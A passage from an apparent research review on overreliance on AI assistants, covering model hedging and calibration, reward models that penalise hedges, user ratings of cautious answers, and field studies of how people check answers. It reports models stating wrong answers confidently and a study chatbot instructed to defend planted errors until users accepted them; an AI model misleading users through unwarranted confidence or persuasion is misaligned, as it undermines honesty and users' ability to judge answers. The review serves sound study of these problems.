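| Model accuracy | People reject without checking | People check and are right 75% of the time | People check and are right 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

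A figure below 1 means that hedging would help even if the model hedged right answers more often than wrong ones, because people's own checks would be more reliable than the model. The middle column may be realistic for hard questions, since people in the hedging experiment who answered the medical questions without an AI were right 74.2% of the time. Some people will check the answer and others will reject it without checking, so the requirement will often lie between the columns.

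Checking also takes time, and in the example 18 of the 28 checks are on answers that were already right. A better display could help people decide what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that collects the doubtful passages in a long response, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. Mei, Liu and colleagues report that 18 participants verified responses more efficiently and with less effort than they did with ordinary confidence cues.

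### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

Models often sound certain even when they aren't. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared how decisive 16 language models sounded with how consistently they answered. For each response, the researchers generated 20 more to the same question and counted the model as confident in a statement from the original if the new responses agreed with it. Another language model rated how decisive the statement sounded.

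A model scored 1 if its wording always matched its confidence. The researchers gave equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often used no hedges, even when their answers varied widely between attempts.

Asking the models to express uncertainty helped somewhat. Using the best simple prompt for each set of questions raised their average scores to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues also developed longer instructions for a model to reflect on its confidence, and report that these improved the score by up to 61%.

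Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It allowed for the possibility that a model uses hedges consistently but differently from people. For example, if a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a reader could learn what the word meant.

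The researchers calculated each model's average confidence when it used a particular phrase, then tested how well that average predicted its confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points on questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions of a different kind. A reader who learned to interpret its hedges on one subject could therefore be misled by them on another.

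Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points. This may be partly because its average confidence varied little from one phrase to another. Readers could therefore learn little from which phrase the model used.

The clearest difference was between hedged and unhedged sentences. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order of confidence across question types, but this consistency depended heavily on counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it hardly changed for one smaller model. Whether a model hedges may therefore be more informative than whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

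Both studies compare a model's wording with how consistently it gives the same answer, not with whether that answer is right. A model that repeats the same false answer 20 times counts as confident, so wording that matched its confidence perfectly would state the error without a hedge. The scores therefore can't show whether a model hedges its wrong answers three times or nine times as often as its right ones.

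Steyvers and colleagues measured internal confidence and found that it ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. This allows a rough estimate of how accurately a model could hedge. The estimate uses the higher figure and assumes that the model's confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model hedges whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off.

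Under these assumptions, the model could hedge wrong answers nine times as often as right ones only by hedging rarely, on about 15% of its wrong answers and 1.7% of its right ones, which would leave most errors without a warning. If a ratio of three to one were enough, because people checked and were right 75% of the time, the model could hedge about 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Those confidence measurements come from older models, and a model that better recognised its own errors could warn about more of them at either ratio.

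## Do users rate cautious answers as less helpful?

Developers often train models on people's ratings, so if people rate answers with warnings lower, a model might not warn about its likely errors even when it can detect them. Many researchers suspect that this training makes models sound confident. But user satisfaction can mean how helpful people find an answer, how much they trust it, whether they would use the system again, or how much of their time it takes.

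### Four outcomes that can move separately

There is little evidence that caution makes answers seem less helpful. Highlighting doubtful figures in the car-buying tool didn't significantly lower people's ratings of the experience. In the Theta experiment, adding links to answers reduced overreliance, and people rated answers without explanations as better justified when they included links.

People in the medical experiment were less confident in the AI's answers when some of them included first-person hedges. But the AI was wrong half the time, so their lower confidence may have been more accurate.

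A fall in willingness to use a system matters more to the company that makes it. First-person hedges lowered willingness scores in the medical experiment, and players of the *REL-A.I.* trivia game were much less willing to work with the hesitant agent again. But those players never saw any answers, so they had little to judge the agent on except its manner.

In the medical experiment, hedges had no measurable effect on how long people took, but highlighting added some time because it prompted follow-up questions.

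*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found that people often preferred a chatbot to a dashboard as a useful and efficient tool, but their preferences shifted towards the dashboard when the researchers asked them to choose based on confidence.

### Models that rarely hedged

The suspicion about training comes largely from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study by some of the researchers behind the *REL-A.I.* game. It examines how models express uncertainty, how people respond, and where the models' habits come from.

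Between June and November 2023, researchers put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, using 49 different instructions. When the instructions didn't mention certainty or reasoning, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the models to express their certainty raised it to 65%.

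When prompts asked for reasoning, certainty or both, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% contained a hedge. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged ones 68%, compared with 75% for random guessing. Hedges were therefore somewhat informative, but a confident phrase didn't reliably indicate a correct answer. The 47% figure comes from now-old models answering hard questions, usually with instructions to comment on certainty, so it isn't the error rate of an ordinary chatbot's answers.

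The researchers then ran a trivia game like the one in *REL-A.I.* with 25 people. Players relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when it began with a confident phrase, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is...". When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

In three further experiments, each with 25 new people, participants saw the whole answer and learned after each of 50 questions whether their decision had been right. Half the answers were wrong. In one group, the agent always hedged its wrong answers and sounded confident about its right ones. Participants in this group quickly learned to use these signals and made the right decision 97% of the time.

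The other two groups used an agent whose wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions and accurate after that. The group whose agent was confident about wrong answers scored 76% in the early rounds and 86% in the later ones, while the group whose agent hedged right answers went from 66% to 98%. Overconfidence seems to have lowered scores for longer than excessive caution did. The groups were small, though, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably raised all the scores.

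### What annotators and a reward model preferred

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Developers then adjust the language model to write responses that score highly.

Zhou and colleagues compared related models from different stages of training. The models hedged more often than they expressed certainty before RLHF, but expressed certainty more often afterwards. An openly available reward model also scored hedged openings lowest, with an average of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for confident openings and 4.03 for plain ones.

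To see whether annotators had the same preference, the researchers counted confident phrases and hedges in the datasets used to train that reward model:

| | Responses annotators chose | Responses they rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Contained a hedge** | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| **Contained a confident phrase** | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues found that, in direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They had expected annotators to favour confident phrases, but found a slight preference against them. They conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

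Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the hedged responses may have been worse in other ways. In the same paper, models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their confident ones, so an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more of them. To test whether people dislike the hedge itself, researchers would have to show them the same answer with and without it.

The reward model's penalty also looks much larger than the annotators' bias. Reward models usually turn the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

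**probability that people prefer the first response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))**

If this model follows that formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means it predicts that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The test used openings such as "I think it's" instead of full responses, so the penalty for hedging may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, the scores suggest that a small bias in the data could have a large effect on training.

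Suppose a language model is about to give a wrong answer and could write either "It's Sydney" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney". A reward model that doesn't detect the error will score the first version higher. After many such comparisons, the language model will hedge less often, even if its answers are no more accurate.

### Reward models still penalise hedges

To control for quality, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models identical responses with a random confidence score attached, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, whether the response was good or bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

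Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, directly tested how five reward models score hedged answers. One was the reward model from Zhou and colleagues' study, and the other four were newer and included the top model in a public ranking. Each model scored answers that began "The answer is" and the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front.

All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in ranking right answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with such a reward model could therefore score higher for stating a wrong answer plainly than for hedging a right one. All five are openly available, and the reward models companies use for their own assistants may behave differently.

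Reward models predict people's preferences imperfectly, so these results don't show that users dislike hedges as much as reward models penalise them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models also favoured vague statements and jargon, and did so to a very different degree than people did.

### Human preferences depend on the setting

More recent evidence on people's own choices comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which analysed seven preference datasets. The researchers used software to identify differences between paired responses, then estimated how each difference related to people's choices, adjusting for response length. The table shows the features closest to hedging or confidence in four of the datasets.

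| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in how often people preferred it |
|---|---|---:|
| **Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data** | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| **Reddit** | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
| **PRISM** | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |
| **Community Alignment** | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1% (not significant) |

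Annotators for PRISM were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a definitive opinion may seem inappropriate. But they disliked responses that declined to give a personal opinion (−14%). They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question without siding too strongly with one view.

The largest penalty for uncertainty is the hardest to interpret because it applies to a feature that combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. Annotators may have objected mainly to replies that give no answer, such as "Could you tell me more?", and less to uncertain answers such as "I'm not sure, but it's probably the battery."

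Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their results mostly concern advice and opinion and provide little evidence about how people rate a hedge on a factual answer. The analysis is also correlational, so it doesn't establish whether hedging itself affects ratings, although a reward model can learn to penalise uncertainty from a correlation alone.

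### From satisfaction ratings to overconfident answers

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* uses these findings to argue that models' habit of stating answers plainly, which people take as confidence, appears to come partly from training. Reward models favour certainty over accuracy, and human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are right. Training models to please people may therefore make the models more likely to mislead them.

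The paper cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim about human raters, but their data don't fully support it. Annotators showed no preference for confident phrases, and the researchers didn't separate right responses from wrong ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one, but it didn't measure this.

Raters who don't prefer confidence might also favour confident but wrong answers because they miss the errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive text, including when researchers deliberately varied the assertiveness. If raters are missing errors, asking them to value honesty wouldn't be enough, and they would also need time or help to check the facts.

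The evidence about reward models and RLHF is stronger than the evidence about users. Experiments show that reward models score the same response higher when it expresses more confidence, and Leng and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF made small models' stated confidence less accurate, even as their answers generally improved. The claim that users are less satisfied with a factual answer because it contains a hedge is still largely an inference from preference data. The direct measurements come mainly from the medical experiment and the *REL-A.I.* game, and both concern people's willingness to use the system more than how helpful they found it.

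### Training models to express doubt

If reward models cause part of the problem, developers can change the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, one of which was to train the reward model further so that it favoured high confidence on responses people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected.

In the second, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training. They removed the confidence statement, scored the answer without it, and compared that score with a running average:

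**adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)**

If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the model's reward. If it scores one point below average, stating 90% confidence subtracts 0.8, while stating 10% confidence adds 0.8. The model therefore earns more reward by expressing high confidence only in its better answers.

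Both methods made stated confidence match accuracy more closely than ordinary RLHF, without making the answers less accurate. For example, the first method reduced one model's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But both rely on the reward model or on people's choices to judge quality, so they can still reward high confidence in a convincing wrong answer.

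Fein and colleagues corrected reward models' penalty for hedging more directly. They compared the numbers inside each model when it read hedged and direct answers, used the average difference to represent hedging, and removed that component from the model's calculations. This reduced the penalty in all five models. The models then preferred direct wording on questions where they could pick out the right answer and hedged wording where they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

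Another option is to collect ratings that reward well-placed doubt. The rating instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) put a response that identifies exactly where it may be wrong in the same category as one that is correct and confident. They distinguish this kind of cautious response from one that expresses uncertainty without specifying what is in doubt.

These methods show that developers can reduce the penalty, but they don't show whether people would like the resulting assistant. Leng and colleagues used benchmarks of open-ended conversation to check that their models remained capable, and Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with their corrected reward models.

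### When does caution cost nothing?

The displays that people minded least usually appeared less often than a general "I'm not sure", pointed to something specific and gave people a way to follow up. The hesitant agent in the *REL-A.I.* game expressed some doubt in every reply, whereas the car-buying tool marked only particular figures, and someone who saw a red number could ask about it again.

Related studies also suggest that people welcome signals they can use. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting parts of a response by how factual they were made the response easier to check and increased trust. They also note that programmers liked having the code they were likely to edit highlighted. One person they interviewed said a confidence indicator could show "how much research I should put in myself".

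None of these studies varied frequency, specificity and usefulness separately, so we can't tell which matters most. Impersonal hedges are an exception. In the medical experiment, they were as frequent and as vague as first-person hedges but didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system.

Users may also differ in how they rate cautious answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) predicts that people with a strong need for a firm answer will prefer an assistant that hides its uncertainty, but the studies of hedged answers it reviews didn't measure personality traits. If the prediction is right, an average rating could obscure a split between users who value expressions of uncertainty and users who resent them.

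People can also be satisfied with a display for the wrong reason. In an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, 12 people who saw a diagram of claims and arguments didn't verify any responses, compared with 5 who saw a single score and 4 who saw shaded words. Some said they were satisfied because the information seemed reliable. Others noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers, and became less willing to base decisions on it.

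The timing of a rating also matters. An annotator usually judges a response soon after reading it and may never learn whether it was right. At that point, the annotator can see that a hedge makes the answer less definite, but can't yet see its benefit. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they could accept a wrong answer that came with low confidence, and some saw the warning as a sign of honesty. They reacted much more strongly to the idea of a confident error, and one said they would "probably not use AI again". The situations were imagined, but the reactions suggest that ratings collected after people discover an error could favour the cautious answer.

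## Do the findings hold when people use real assistants?

Most experiments on explanations, sources and hedges gave paid participants prepared answers to questions researchers had chosen, and about half of those answers were wrong. People using a real assistant ask their own questions, can reply to the answers, and usually get correct ones. These differences probably lead the experiments to overstate how readily people accept wrong answers in some ways and understate it in others.

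### Questions, stakes and participants

Hard questions probably lead to overstated findings because, as in the Theta experiment by Kim and colleagues, a wrong answer often agrees with what the participant already believes. People who use an assistant for their own work may know enough to notice more of its errors. But the difference may be small for factual questions, which people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

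Low stakes probably have the same effect. A mistake in a trivia experiment costs at most a small bonus, so participants may not bother to check answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of language models. About 11% of the users said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70–80% for information that had to be correct. These are self-reports, and the same paper cites a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on language models' output without verifying it.

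Paid online participants may make little effort, which would increase overreliance. But researchers often warn them that answers may be wrong, ask them to judge accuracy and test whether they are paying attention, which could make them more careful than usual. Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors the researchers planted, while wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors when ratings were off by four points, but only 29% when they were off by two.

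Experts can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a study in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them.

It's harder to say what difference a single prepared response makes in a conversation, where a follow-up question may lead the model to correct itself or to produce another argument for its mistake. Longer use may also increase trust. *Authorship Drift* (2026) reports that people's trust in a language model rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn, on a seven-point scale, while they used it to write. The increases occurred mainly among people who started with less trust, and the ratings don't show whether people accepted more wrong answers.

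The models have also changed. When Yazan and colleagues planned their experiment with warm and neutral chatbots, they looked for questions that AI search systems had answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them. They wrote new questions on which online sources conflict. For example, some sources say that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, in 2006, but bottlenose dolphins had already done so in 2001.

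Errors that also appear on the web are harder to catch, because a user who searches to check an answer can find the same mistake there. Experiments with older models may therefore overstate how well checking works against the errors that newer models still make.

### How often people look at an assistant's references

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed 12 undergraduates using nine real assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They gave the students a set of questions and asked them to study each answer and judge its accuracy. They didn't mention the references, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked on them.

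The hovering and clicking rates were both below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. By comparison, people in the Theta experiment opened at least one link in about a quarter of the tasks that offered links.

That comparison is rough because Ouyang and Narechania don't specify in their findings whether the rates are shares of answers or of individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in their tests, so a 12% click rate per reference would mean about one click per answer. The study was also small and preliminary, and they describe their findings as a snapshot from July 2025.

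Even so, participants were told to judge accuracy, which probably encouraged them to look at the references. Everyday users get no such instruction, although they may care more about questions they chose themselves. Participants may also have learned enough without clicking, because seven of the nine assistants responded when someone hovered over a reference, usually by showing a preview.

Participants were satisfied with most assistants, usually rating them above 4 out of 5. This was true even of Qwen, whose references scored 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without checking them. But an answer with poor references can still be right, so the satisfaction wasn't necessarily misplaced.

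People who check an assistant's answers may not use its references. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot supplied links with its answers, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Participants mostly found pages by other means, which a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot made easy. Click rates on references can therefore greatly understate how much people check.

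### Planted errors in live conversations

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 77 people recruited from two universities converse freely with a chatbot based on GPT-4, but controlled its errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks. They did one of these, a ranking task, both with and without the chatbot.

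| Task | Errors the researchers planted | Measure of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert** | A wrong ranking, with plausible reasons | How much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without |
| **Summarise a 700-word scientific article** | 11 altered facts | Share of these errors in the person's summary |
| **Plan a trip to Copenhagen** | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of these errors in the person's plan |

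Researchers can use these measures to score overreliance when there is no single answer to accept or reject. But the measures have weaknesses. For example, someone who writes a shorter travel plan will probably include fewer of the false details, even if they haven't noticed that any are false.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers used software to group similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and looked for patterns that went with high or low overreliance.

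During the trip-planning task, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs that they left unedited. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the summaries, people with high overreliance again moved large blocks of text, while others made small, precise edits.

In the ranking task, people with high overreliance kept returning to the chatbot as they placed each item, while those with low overreliance read its response first and then completed the ranking themselves. In the other two tasks, none of the patterns associated with high overreliance included an initial period of reading the instructions or article.

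Some of these links are almost automatic, since anyone who pastes a paragraph unedited also pastes its errors. Reading the task first is a more interesting sign because it happens before the person has accepted anything. But careful people may both read first and catch more errors, so making everyone read first might not help. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to predict who will over-rely.

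In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and revised a message to the chatbot. They seemed to have doubts (one wrote "But there is no air on the moon?"), yet this pattern was associated with high overreliance. One participant with high overreliance described discussing the disagreements with the chatbot and said "it convinced me".

A follow-up question can therefore make overreliance worse, but this experiment probably exaggerates the danger. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to justify its errors when participants asked about them, whereas an ordinary model might have corrected itself. The time limit may also have encouraged people to copy answers without checking them. Because everyone used the same kind of chatbot, the study can't show whether explanations, links or hedges work differently in a live conversation.

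### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan and colleagues found even larger differences in how often people checked answers. Of their 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions and 63 visited none at all, so an average rate of checking would describe neither group.

People were no more likely to visit ordinary web pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were less likely to visit them if they generally trusted chatbots, and more likely if they thought the question was too difficult for the chatbot. Thinking so did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it made them more likely to reject both.

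Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages was not associated with greater accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers had chosen a common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using them to check answers. But participants did no better on the questions where they used such tools more than they usually did. People who used them more often may already have been better at the task.

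The warm chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, but otherwise gave the same answers as the neutral one. Its warmth didn't affect whether people checked. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = .030), but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large (p = .057). The evidence doesn't show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers.

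People were also not significantly less accurate with the warm chatbot on the questions it got wrong. This is possible because each question had more than one wrong option.

Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, and the warm one 5.66. If warmth increases agreement, experiments that present answers as a plain block of text may understate how readily people accept answers from a friendly assistant.

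Participants probably checked answers more than people do in ordinary use. Most people abandoned the survey after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to being asked to install a browser extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually committed, and they knew the extension was recording the pages they visited.

### What people question in everyday conversations

Records of real conversations avoid many of these problems, because users chose their own questions and didn't know that researchers would later study how they checked the answers. Biswas and Lin analysed conversations from two collections. One contains publicly shared exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains exchanges that ChatGPT users had agreed to contribute.

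Biswas and Lin define scrutiny as checking or challenging an answer. A user checks by asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and challenges by disputing the answer or proposing a correction. Any other reply that continues from the answer counts as accepting it. Users scrutinised 28.7% of the checkable claims and recommendations they replied to.

This scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user first asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%). Users were also more likely to scrutinise an answer if they had scrutinised the previous one, but mainly because some conversations contained more scrutiny throughout.

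Several features of an answer made people more likely to check or challenge it. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability of doing so relative to accepting the answer, after adjusting for topic, answer length and other factors.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Expresses uncertainty** | +10% | +4% |
| **Suggests verifying the information** | +23% | +24% |
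| **Includes a web address** | +73% | +86% |
| **Refuses part of the request** | +83% | +109% |

The figures for web addresses come from a separate analysis that adjusted for the platform but not the exact model. Some users may have got a link because they had already questioned an earlier answer, so the figures don't show that links make people sceptical.

Context also matters. In conversations about technical help, uncertain answers were associated with users checking slightly more and challenging less. Visible reasoning was associated more with challenging than with checking in the shared conversations, but more with checking in the other collection.

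These features are weak predictors of what a particular user will do. When Biswas and Lin used them to predict whether the next reply would accept, check or challenge the answer, the predictions scored 0.55, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Predictions based on the conversation's subject, purpose and how far it had progressed scored slightly higher, at 0.59. A display that has a clear effect in an experiment may therefore have only a small effect in everyday use, where many other things influence what people do.

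The 28.7% figure may overstate how often people check, because the analysis leaves out answers that nobody replied to, and many of those users may have accepted the answer and left. But it could also be an underestimate. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches outside the chat, so someone who checked an answer elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it. The records also don't show which answers were right, so the analysis can't separate overreliance from appropriate reliance.

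Even when the records show users questioning an answer, this may be a weak check. A user who writes "Are you sure?" is asking the same model that gave the answer, as the participants who doubted the survival ranking did.

### Do people check less as models improve?

Experiments differ from ordinary use most in how often the assistant is wrong. Participants in a typical experiment encounter several errors within an hour, while someone using an accurate model may go for days without encountering one. If people become less careful when errors are rare, acceptance rates measured with a model that is wrong half the time will underestimate how often people accept a more accurate model's answers.

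Research on human monitoring gives some reason to expect this. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a well-documented decline in people's ability to detect a signal as it becomes rarer and they have to watch for longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare faults, so verifying output can cost more when it is highly accurate. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. But chatbot users aren't inspectors watching for faults, and they may never have been vigilant.

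People who become less vigilant won't necessarily accept more wrong answers in total. In the Theta experiment, participants already accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or links. Even if that rose to 100%, people asking the same number of questions would accept fewer wrong answers if the model made at least 22% fewer errors. However, people may ask a better model more questions. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, better screening halves an agency's error rate, but applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

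The effect on warnings and links is harder to predict. The cautious display in the earlier invented example broke even at a model accuracy of 75%. If people become complacent and the display's gain on wrong answers halves, the break-even accuracy falls to 60%. But complacent people may also ignore warnings on right answers, which would reduce the loss. And if they would otherwise accept nearly every error, a display that gets their attention could prevent more errors.

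None of the experiments on explanations, citations or expressions of uncertainty varied the model's accuracy widely enough to test whether people become less careful when errors are rare. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues comes closest, because the model mostly gave good answers on the four tasks before the one it tended to get wrong. But the study had no comparison group that saw errors earlier, so it can't show whether the earlier good answers made people less careful.

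First impressions might also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, however, the correctness of the chatbot's first answer had no significant effect on people's agreement with the chatbot, their accuracy or their checking. People may not have realised when the first answer was wrong.

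*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it made a mistake on an easy task than after a mistake on a hard one. If newer models fail mainly on hard questions, even the mistakes people notice may do little to make them more careful.

Studies of longer use suggest that experience with errors doesn't always reduce trust. Ryser and colleagues found that 68% of the users they surveyed had come across false but plausible answers. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly. A few seem to have lost trust only when they saw the survey's example. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites a field study in which logistics professionals came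 to trust an AI system more over time, although they recognised its imperfections.

In the three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people's use of AI for difficult problems rose from 50.0% to 74.0%, while their confidence in verifying the results fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. They may have become worse at checking, become more realistic about how hard it is, or started giving the AI harder problems. The figures don't show how many wrong answers people accepted, but they suggest that people may rely on an assistant more even as they feel less able to check its answers.
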